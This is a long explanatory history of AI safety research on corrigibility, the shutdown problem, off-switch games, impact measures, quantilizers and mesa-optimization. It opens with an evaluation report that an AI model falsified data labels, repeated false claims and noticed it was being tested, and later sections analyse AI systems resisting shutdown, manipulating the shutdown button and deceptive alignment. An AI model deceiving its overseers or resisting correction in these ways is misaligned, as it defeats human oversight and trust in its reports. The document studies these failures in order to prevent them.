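Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found a small number of cases in which Astra misled people. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Anyone who relied on its account of its own work in those cases would have been wrong, which is the weakness Saunders saw in asking a system for an explanation. At its highest effort setting, Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in about half of the samples. Apollo therefore didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

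The cause of the decline is still uncertain. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat internal computation without writing out the steps. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

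Grading the reasoning would risk teaching a model to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI is therefore looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without rewarding concealment, and for ways to monitor a model's internal activity instead of its words. It is also considering "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. This resembles the report Christiano proposed in 2016, and developers would again have to reward a model for admitting things the overseer might never have found.

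## Designing for mistakes in the objective: shutdown, side effects and mild optimization

Any of these ways of learning an objective can produce a wrong one, so all three 2016 programmes also looked for designs that would stay safe if that happened. MIRI expected programmers to make mistakes and a very capable system to resist correction. Amodei and his co-authors doubted that designers could list everything a robot might damage on the way to its goal. Russell's group hoped that a robot uncertain about people's goals would let them stop it.

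### The shutdown problem

MIRI introduced the term "corrigibility" in a paper released on 18 October 2014. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a system that maximizes a utility function U will usually do better by U if it keeps maximizing U. It therefore has a reason to stop its programmers from giving it a different function, even if it knows the new function is the one they meant to give it. Programmers can fix a bug in ordinary software because the software doesn't interfere. A very capable system might hide the bug, or behave well only until it was too powerful to correct.

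Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it meets at least these conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems that it builds.

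Programmers could try to get this behaviour by penalizing deception. But the system would still gain by misleading them, so it would search for ways to do so that the formal definition of "deception" didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster whose heating coil burns the bread. They wanted a system with no incentive to deceive.

They studied a small version of the problem. A system has a shutdown button, and its programmers have written two utility functions: U_N for normal operation, which may be flawed, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into one function U that

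1. makes the system shut down when someone presses the button,
2. gives it no incentive to prevent a press,
3. gives it no incentive to cause a press,
4. gives it an incentive to build only systems that also obey the button, and
5. otherwise makes it maximize U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The system can lower this chance to 10% by hiding its mistakes, or raise it to 90% by alarming people. Either trick takes effort, which reduces the value of normal operation to 9.

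| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The system leaves the shutdown button alone when shutting down is worth about as much to it as normal operation. If the button becomes easier to manipulate, the two values have to match more closely. Keeping them equal is hard because the value of normal operation changes as the system acts. For example, a system that wins a lottery has much more to lose from a shutdown than it did before.

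Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps adjusting the values. If somebody presses the button, the system gets U_S plus a compensation f:

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

If the system expects a utility of 10 from normal operation and 4 from shutting down, f is the difference, 6. If it wins a lottery and then expects 1,000 from normal operation and still 4 from shutting down, f rises to 996. The LessWrong page *Utility indifference* describes a report by Armstrong as the first proposed technical solution to any part of the corrigibility problem.

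A system with this compensation shuts down when someone presses the button, and it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery at a building site, and making the machinery obey the button would take slightly more effort. The system would leave the feature out, however dangerous the machinery would be after a shutdown, because the compensation makes up for any loss that follows a press.

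Compensation can also give the system a reason to get itself shut down after bad luck. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. Compensation makes a shutdown worth 10 too. The system therefore expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm. A system that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

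The system behaves this way because it chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats this kind of "ignorance" as a separate design approach, and reports that it is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin example, but expected the machinery example to be harder. They add that even "shut down" is difficult to define. Stopping a crane immediately could endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished building could keep part of the system running for days.

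### The off-switch game

In November 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed an alternative in *The Off-Switch Game*. MIRI's system could at best be indifferent to its button, and they wanted a robot that would gain by leaving its off switch alone. They started from the problem that even a robot with no survival instinct has a reason to disable the switch because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper studied a single decision using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot serves a person's reward function without knowing what that function is.

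The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the human knows which is true. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average.

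Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about the action. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of what the robot proposed, waiting would be worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure which.

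People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 6/13, or about 46%. The robot therefore tolerates a lot of human error, but less as it grows more confident. If it learns enough to give the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it bypasses any human who errs more than about 9.5% of the time. If it is certain the action is good, it bypasses any human who errs at all.

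Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action and π′(U) its slope, which shows how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. Let C be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to wait is

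Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. The first term, which has to outweigh this loss, grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human tells good actions from bad ones.

A robot should sometimes act without waiting for a human to decide whether to switch it off. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler would probably press the off switch for no good reason. Designers also can't make a robot safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible about its objective, because it would then choose actions too poorly to be useful. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions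 to choose from, which suggests that oversight will be harder to preserve in complex tasks.

Interruptions can also affect what a robot learns. Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route is worth 10, but people stop it there so often that the route averages 5. The robot may learn to take a longer route worth 6, where nobody stops it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied "safely interruptible" agents, which would not learn to avoid interruptions. They used off-policy learning methods, which can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such methods can learn the best policy for a given reward function as if nobody had interfered, if there are limits on how often people interrupt. But the methods do not give an agent that understands its off switch a reason to keep it.

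### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI had objected to this kind of solution in 2014, two years before the off-switch game. They wrote that an agent could be uncertain about what is right and learn from people, but would still resist changes to the framework it used for learning. If that framework was flawed, the agent's uncertainty would not help the programmers fix it.

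Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction. The programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling the system that they are dissatisfied. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain that inner satisfaction is the right goal.

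Taylor and colleagues repeated the objection in July 2016. They accepted that uncertainty might make a system careful with its operators, but said this would not remove its incentive to resist them, which would return as soon as the system became confidently wrong. Their topic, averting instrumental incentives, was broader than shutdown. Following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, they expected systems with almost any goal to protect that goal, avoid destruction, gather resources and improve their own abilities. They hoped for one method that would remove all such incentives, including ones nobody had foreseen.

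One idea was a system that models itself as flawed, and so has an incentive to shut down as soon as people try to shut it down. A simple version would list the ways it might be flawed and choose the action that does best on average across the list, but the same problem returns if the list is wrong.

Yudkowsky's objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, concerns what happens once the system has learned all it can. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's response to CHAI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off-switch game is limited because the robot's only source of information about the action is the human's decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

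Suppose the robot in the example can discover the action's true value by itself, but investigating reduces the value it gets by 1. If it disables the switch, investigates, and acts only if the action is good, its expected value is 7 − 1 = 6. Waiting for the human is still worth 7 − 13e. The robot now bypasses her if she errs more than 1/13 of the time, or about 8%, whereas the threshold was 46% before.

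Once the robot has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to keep deferring to them. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could remove, the robot acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A capable robot can foresee this, so it may avoid shutdown from the start to make sure it is still running when it has finished learning.

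A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that a robot no longer needs to defer once it has learned people's values correctly. That is true if its designers chose a learning procedure that leads to the right values, but MIRI wanted corrigibility as protection in case they hadn't. Uncertainty can make a robot cautious while it learns, but it can't replace a sound learning procedure. The 2022 post gives the example of an AI that is sure it should cover the universe in paperclips and is uncertain only about people's favourite colour. More evidence would help it choose the colour, but it would go on making paperclips.

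*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) made a similar point with formal scenarios in which programmers' errors in the set of possible reward functions can remove the system's incentive to follow shutdown instructions. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the programmers forget the harmful case, so the robot believes that its action is worth either +10 or +2. It then has no reason to expect a rational human to stop it. If she tries, it can only conclude that she is making a mistake, and if it thinks mistakes are at all likely, it does better by acting without waiting.

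Carey argues that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, it might be enough for one small, verified part of the program to work correctly, so that nobody has to trust all of the system's beliefs and reward functions. He also discusses difficulties with simple ways of achieving this. Engineers put a physical emergency stop on a machine for a similar reason, although a capable system might find a way around the stop if it had an incentive to.

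*AGI Safety Literature Review* cites opposing views on robots that ignore a shutdown command because they think the human is mistaken. Milli and colleagues consider this a feature, while Carey considers it a bug. The example of a toddler giving the command in a car supports the first view, and the example of a robot whose beliefs leave out the harmful case supports the second. The robot reasons correctly from its beliefs in both examples, so designers can't tell from its reasoning alone which situation they are in.

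### Later versions of the shutdown problem

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty by adding a chance move at the start that decides what the action is worth. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal about her preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate them. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. The paper concludes that designers should not use models that give estimates without representing uncertainty. Like the original game, it covers a single exchange and leaves repeated ones for later work.

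Critch and Krueger suggested in 2020 that experiments should test ways besides uncertainty about reward to make systems accept correction. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) takes the unusual approach of making the AI seek shutdown. Such a system might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, a problem that Soares and his co-authors had raised (see the last row of the table on the shutdown button). The paper argues that its proposal can overcome this problem.

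*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of MIRI's requirements across a class of environments. In these environments, an agent can shut down and receive zero reward from then on, or it can rewire its reward and receive a constant amount more than twice the normal maximum. The theorem covers the class as a whole, so a design with one reward function might still work in a particular environment.

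The proposed way around the theorem is to rank several reward functions in strict order of priority. The agent would first satisfy the functions that protect shutdown and rule out tampering and catastrophic actions. It would use its task reward only to choose among the remaining actions, so no amount of task reward could outweigh the safety functions. But designers would still have to define tampering and catastrophe correctly, so a smaller version of the value specification problem remains.

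### Side effects and impact measures

A robot that leaves its off switch alone can still do damage before anyone presses the switch. If a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might then damage the wall or short-circuit a socket. Amodei and colleagues looked for a general way to make the robot avoid such harm.

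They had two reasons to think this might be possible. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Different tasks also often have the same unwanted effects. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Designers might therefore train a penalty for side effects on many tasks and reuse it on a new one.

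They could also write the penalty themselves. In the simplest version, the robot loses points according to the distance d(s, s₀) between the current state s and the starting state s₀. This discourages it from breaking the vase, but it also gives the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If a person puts a cup of coffee on a desk, the office moves away from its starting state, and the robot can regain points by removing the cup.

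A better version compares what happens under the robot's policy with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The person would have put down the coffee anyway, so the robot loses no points for it. But "doing nothing" can have side effects too, since a robot that stops its motors while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggest instead using a policy that designers know to be safe as the baseline, then looking for improvements on it.

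Either penalty depends on how the system describes the world. A spinning fan stays in the same state if the description includes only whether it is on, but its state changes constantly if the description includes the position of each blade. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in which the system summarizes the world in a few important features. It then measures how far the probabilities of those features under its own policy differ from their probabilities under a passive one.

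This still fails when people want the system to have a large effect. Suppose an operator asks for a house. Living in it will change the operator's career and spending for years, and none of these changes would have happened if the system had done nothing. The system can therefore reduce its measured impact by building the house and preventing the operator from entering.

Made-up numbers show why a stronger penalty doesn't help. Say the house earns 100 points, and the impact penalty is 20 for building it and another 50 for having the operator live there. A house that the operator can use scores 30. If locking the operator out adds a penalty of only 1 instead of the 50, a locked house scores 79. Doubling the penalty lowers these scores to −40 and 58, so the system still builds the locked house, and a usable house is now worse than no house.

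Taylor and colleagues suggest separating effects by their causes. If a system is asked to build a house, the operator's new life in it follows from achieving the goal, while destroying a neighbour's house for materials does not. The system could penalize only effects that don't follow from the goal. This distinction is imperfect. The house might collapse because of a bad design, and the system wouldn't be penalized because the collapse follows from building the house. It would be penalized for spending money on materials, which the operator would accept. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that the system also ask the operator about possible effects.

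Soares and Fallenstein had already pointed out in 2014 that "low impact" was hard to define for a machine that is part of the world. Its memory is physical, so the machine can't compute anything without affecting the world. Its answers also influence its programmers, who then influence everything else in unpredictable ways. A rule that allows these effects has to distinguish them from the ones the programmers want to prevent.

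Designers could penalize a robot's potential influence as well as the changes it makes. For instance, they might not want it to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to spill any. One existing measure of potential influence, empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that an agent's future actions can share with its future state. An agent has little empowerment when it is locked in a small room and more when it has the key.

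Amodei and colleagues show that empowerment measures precise control better than it measures harm. If an agent has a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes, the choice to press it or not counts as only one bit of empowerment. If someone in the room is writing down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as possible, even if the notes have no further effect. Penalizing empowerment could also lead the agent to break a vase so that it no longer has the power to break it later.

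Their other suggestions try to capture why side effects are bad. A robot could be uncertain about its reward function but believe that random changes are probably harmful, so it would have a reason to change as little as possible. It could also earn reward for making its goal easy to infer from its actions. If it moves a box and breaks three vases, an observer may be unsure what it was trying to do, so the reward would indirectly discourage unnecessary damage. Both ideas were preliminary, and Amodei and colleagues did not expect any impact measure to replace testing or careful thought about particular failures.

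"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed an experiment in which an agent moves a block through a room of vases without being told to avoid them. The vases would be in different places each time, so the agent couldn't memorize a safe path. The next year, DeepMind's gridworlds included a similar test, in which an agent has to push a box out of its way without leaving it stuck in a corner. The suite also tested whether agents would interfere with interruptions and whether they could explore safely. Neither of the two deep reinforcement-learning agents tested solved the suite's problems satisfactorily.

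### Safe exploration

An agent with the right objective can also do serious damage while it is still learning what its actions do. Many learning methods explore by choosing some actions at random, or by assuming that an untried action may be good. A bad choice might lose a few points in a video game, but it may crash a robot helicopter. A little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and must decide whether to buy a tiger or a book about them.

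Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if they know all the dangers in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues describe safe exploration as perhaps the most studied of their five problems. Existing methods let an agent practise in simulation, start from human demonstrations, or optimize for the worst case instead of the average. Others let it explore only where a trusted policy could recover from its mistakes, so a helicopter may dive if that policy can still pull out in time. Asking a person to check risky actions brings back the problem of scalable oversight, because the agent may try too many things too quickly for anyone to judge.

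### Mild optimization

A system that searches hard enough can find ways around an impact penalty. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system under such a penalty putting all its resources into preventing bystanders from noticing its work. Another system has to make only 1,000 paperclips but uses everything available to check its count and its sensors. Because limiting the goal is not enough, research on mild optimization also tries to limit the system's effort.

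Engineers already limited optimization. They stopped training a model early to keep it from fitting the training data too closely, and they restricted how far ahead computer opponents could search in games so that people could enjoy playing against them. Many systems were also mild only because they were weak, but this protection disappears as they improve. A limit on a system's computing power may also fail if the system can acquire more computers. Mild optimization therefore depends partly on removing the incentive to gather resources.

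Bostrom suggested that an agent could look for a plan that is good enough instead of the best one, which economists call satisficing. Suppose it has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and the agent can accept this plan because it may well meet the threshold. Bostrom acknowledged that a threshold rules out plans that are too likely to fail but doesn't rule out extreme ones.

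Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action before the system takes its goal into account. It then ranks the actions by how likely they are to succeed, keeps, for example, the top 1%, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their base probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and one of them does 100 units of hidden harm. Choosing at random from the whole list gives an expected harm of 0.1 units. If the harmful action looks the most successful, a maximizer will choose it and do all 100 units of harm. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 10 actions has at most a 1/10 chance of taking the harmful one, so its expected harm is at most 10 units.

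More generally, choosing from the top 1% can make any action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold, whichever actions are harmful. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy if the designer knows only a limit on the average harm of actions drawn from the base distribution and assumes that the harm falls in the worst possible places. Quantilizing is useful when the objective may be wrong because the designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful.

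The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 10 of the 1,000 actions each do 100 units of harm, the average harm is 1 and the limit rises to 100, so the quantilizer may do no better than a maximizer. The limit applies to each decision separately, so harm can add up over many decisions. If only one action in 1,000 would solve the task, the quantilizer picks it at most a tenth of the time. Taylor and colleagues describe the main difficulty as finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and still likely to contain a solution in its top 1%.

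"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" proposed testing mild optimization in video games with deliberate glitches that only a very clever sequence of actions would exploit. Researchers could look for methods that earned a high score without using the glitches. OpenAI's boat race, five months later, was an unplanned version of this test, and the agent's objective gave it no incentive to stop at a good score.

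Large language models have since supplied a plausible base distribution. A model that has learned to predict human text gives some probability to every possible answer, and most of the likely answers resemble things people would write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have commonly penalized a model for moving too far from the original model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty limits how far training can change the model's behavior to raise its score from the reward model, and the reasoning behind it is much like Taylor's.

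The protection is weaker than a quantilizer's, however, because the divergence is an average. In the example with 1,000 actions, choosing evenly among the top 10 gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. A policy that takes the costly action half the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other 999, has a divergence of about 2.8. It is closer to the base distribution by this measure, but its expected cost is 50, compared with at most 10 for the quantilizer.

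## What the 2016 agendas left out

Impact measures and off switches can limit the damage from a wrong objective, but they don't determine what the right objective is. MIRI's 2014 agenda listed that as an open question. The 2016 agendas mostly left it out, along with some of the technical problems that had worried MIRI most.

### What people ought to want, and whose wishes count

Soares and Fallenstein imagined people building a machine to do "what they would want, if they were better people". Those people don't know the answer to every query the machine might send them, which is the problem of normative uncertainty.

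Averaging across moral views doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how much a broken promise counts against happiness, and neither view determines that. Suppose a machine assigns 60% probability to the view that only happiness matters and 40% to the view that people must keep their promises. It could make many people happier by breaking a promise. If breaking the promise scores +10 on the first view and −5 on the second, the average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so the machine breaks it. If breaking it scores −20 on the second view, the average is −2, so the machine keeps it.

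Bostrom suggested an indirect approach in which the system works out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein note that Christiano had sketched one way to formalize this in 2014, but they thought the problem was still largely philosophical.

The agendas also left open whose preferences the machine should learn. In the main text it learns its operators' preferences, and a footnote adds "or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures". The agendas warned that operators with total control of a superintelligent machine would hold unprecedented power, and called for the machine to serve other people's common interest too. They postponed the ethical questions because any answer would require a working method of value learning. This is a fair reason to start with the method, but the method and the ethics are not fully separable,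 because a method that learns from one operator gives no guidance when two operators disagree.

Concrete Problems excludes these questions by defining an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. If a landlord builds a system to find tenants who will put up with being overcharged, and it works, there has been no accident. Amodei and colleagues made this omission deliberately, listing fairness, abuse and economic policy as separate topics and strongly supporting work on them. The omission is also easy to defend for the examples they chose, since nobody needs a moral theory to see that a robot shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

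MIRI's machine-learning agenda aims for AI systems that serve their operators' interests, and Taylor had deliberately excluded the goal of learning what people would value after reflection. Russell's group kept human values as the target, but cooperative inverse reinforcement learning includes only one human, who already knows what she wants. Russell's new centre listed trade-offs among people as a topic it might take up later.

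The agendas also gave no account of what human values are. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that the usual answer, a utility function inferred from choices, is inadequate because it treats a preference as a black box. In one test he cites, a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only two, even though they understand the rule. Someone who looked only at their choices would infer that they want fewer treats.

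Sotala also points out that a record of choices doesn't show how to extend a value to a new situation. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change did landowners little harm and made air travel possible, but a system with data only on people's preference for the old rule, and not on their reasons, could not have inferred that the change was worth making.

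He proposes that values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the feelings attached to these concepts partly encode how good those situations are. He gives more weight to what people like than to what they want, because people can want things they don't like, as in a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It may help a system find out what people value, but it doesn't establish what they ought to value, because people can also take pleasure in cruelty.

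Philosophers have continued to work on normative uncertainty. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024) connects AI alignment with the argument that evolution gives people reason to doubt some of their moral beliefs. It favours a parliamentary approach and suggests ways to develop and test it. In a moral parliament, each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain over decisions. In the example of the promise, delegates for happiness might give way in return for support on something else. Nobody would have to convert one view's points into the other's, but the designers would still have to choose the delegates.

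### Superintelligence and near-certain guarantees

Amodei and colleagues set aside scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these made discussion needlessly speculative. In the August 2016 conversation that Conn published, Amodei called his difference with people like Bostrom "more tactical". He thought extreme scenarios might eventually arise and would involve the same five problems in a much more powerful system. But he wanted problems researchers could test now, so they could see which part of a problem a system had, change something, and test again.

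The tactic helped Amodei reach sceptics. He said that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly spoken against long-term worries, reacted very positively to the paper. Amodei thought much of the doubt had been about vagueness, since nobody had known how to work on the subject.

MIRI kept both superintelligence and the demand for near-perfect reliability. To see how much the second demand adds, suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100,000 decisions. Over a million decisions it makes about ten mistakes, which would be superb for a speech recognizer. But if a single mistake could be catastrophic, the system must make none, and the chance of that is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of making a million decisions without a mistake, the system can err only about once in 100 million decisions.

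Amodei and colleagues praised an engineering project that met high standards of this kind, the formal verification of the US federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, but added that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. They looked for weaker guarantees that engineers could check. Most machine-learning systems are implicitly guaranteed to work only if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data, a condition that rarely holds and is hard to verify. A better system might need the two distributions to match in only a few respects.

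According to MIRI, the approaches differed in where they started. Its 2014 agenda began with the least understood long-term problems, and Concrete Problems began with those that applied most directly to existing systems. Both seem reasonable, and a field can do both at once.

The two agendas conflict, though, over how much testing can show. Amodei's cycle of testing and fixing works if a faulty system looks faulty when people test it. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI argue that a system that knows its programmers would repair its objective has an incentive to hide the defect. That was hypothetical in 2016, but by 2026 Apollo Research was cautious about GPT-6 Astra's good results because the model often remarked that it might be in a test. This supports MIRI's concern, but it also partly supports Amodei's tactics, because researchers found the problem by testing a system they could study.

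### The theory of reliable reasoning

Four of the 2014 agenda's topics concerned how to build a reliable reasoner. MIRI carried over part of one, realistic world-models, into its work on environmental goals. Neither Concrete Problems nor MIRI's machine-learning agenda covers the other three: decision theory, reasoning in limited time, and trusting a smarter successor. MIRI left those to the older agenda, on which it planned to keep spending about half its research time.

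One of these missing topics is how a machine could trust a smarter successor that it is about to build. The machine can't check everything the successor will do, because if it could predict all of the successor's actions, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning as a whole. Soares and Fallenstein compare verifying that a military drone follows its rules of engagement with verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war.

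Suppose both machines accept only what they can prove, and both use the same axioms. The first machine would like to prove, for every claim φ, that if the successor proves φ, then φ is true:

⊢ Prov(φ) → φ

If a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" for some claim φ, it can also prove φ. This result in logic is called Löb's theorem. A machine that could prove the quoted statement for every claim could therefore prove every claim, including that 0 = 1. So a machine with consistent axioms can't fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could trust one with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

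Soares and Fallenstein accept the objection that real machines will reason with probabilities rather than proofs, but report that many of the same obstacles carry over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. They also mention the objection that topics like decision theory sound like general AI research. They concede that progress on these topics might make intelligent systems easier to build, but expect it to help much more with building aligned ones.

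The researchers chose topics where progress seemed possible, few people were working, results would help with safety in particular, and the work couldn't safely be handed over to an AI system. The last condition explains much of what they emphasized. A capable AI system could do useful work on computer vision even if its own vision were poor at first. But people who didn't understand probability theory would have trouble saying what they wanted if they asked the system to find good ways of revising beliefs.

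Companies have since built very capable systems without such a theory. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that powerful systems might arrive before the tools to use them safely, so this doesn't refute their agenda. They claimed that without a theory, confidence in a system would have to rest on testing and intuition. That fairly describes how developers now decide whether to release a model, although their tests are much better than those available in 2014. But this particular theory might not have helped. Modern language models are not agents that prove theorems about their successors, and nobody has shown how to turn results about ideal reasoners into guarantees about trained neural networks.

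### Objectives formed inside trained models

The most important omission may be the question of whether a trained system would pursue the objective it was trained on or one of its own. The 2016 agendas mostly ask how to choose a good objective and train a system on it, and they don't discuss this question as a problem in its own right. "Risks from Learned Optimization" addressed it in 2019.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that score well, but the network it produces usually isn't. Similarly, a bottle cap is effective at keeping water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer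 who searched for a way to do that.

Training could produce a network that runs its own search for ways to meet an objective, if searching is a good way to solve the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. The programmers choose only the objective used in training, which the paper calls the base objective. Training selects networks that score well on the base objective, even if their mesa-objectives differ from it.

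Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door. In training, every door is red and nothing else is, so an agent that searches for doors and one that searches for red things earn the same score. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to a red object, though the second may navigate just as well. The later CoinRun experiment, which had a coin at the end of each level, resembles this example but didn't establish that the agent had an internal objective.

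Value specification therefore has two parts. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the network's own objective to the training objective. Even a perfect solution to one doesn't solve the other. The red-seeking agent, for example, had a good reward function but learned a different objective. The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to some other objective.

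The idea was partly present in 2016. LessWrong's page *mesa optimization* traces a similar thought to a 2003 mailing-list message by Wei Dai. The fullest early version is Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which LessWrong attributes to Yudkowsky and LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates to "probably" 2016. It describes how natural selection, while optimizing for reproduction, produced human brains that pursue goals of their own, and warns that an advanced AI might similarly turn one of its parts into an optimizer with its own goals. In one example, a part takes over the whole system to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

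Arbital also lists ways to stay safe, such as optimizing too weakly to produce such a "daemon" or restricting the search to designs that couldn't contain one. According to Arbital, all systems at the time seemed too weak for the problem to arise. Its account differs from the 2019 paper mainly in emphasis. Arbital's examples concern an advanced AI that optimizes its own parts, while Hubinger and colleagues focus on the ordinary training of neural networks. They also wanted to replace the term "daemon", which they thought was misleadingly human.

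None of the eight topics in MIRI's machine-learning agenda covers the possibility that a trained system pursues a different objective from the one used to train it, even though Yudkowsky was a co-author and Taylor wrote two posts about daemons while at MIRI. Taylor and colleagues come close when they doubt that anyone could be sure a system was learning people's true goals and not "a superficially similar set". But they define a system as having goals if it "is optimizing some objective function", which doesn't clearly distinguish the training objective from the one the system pursues.

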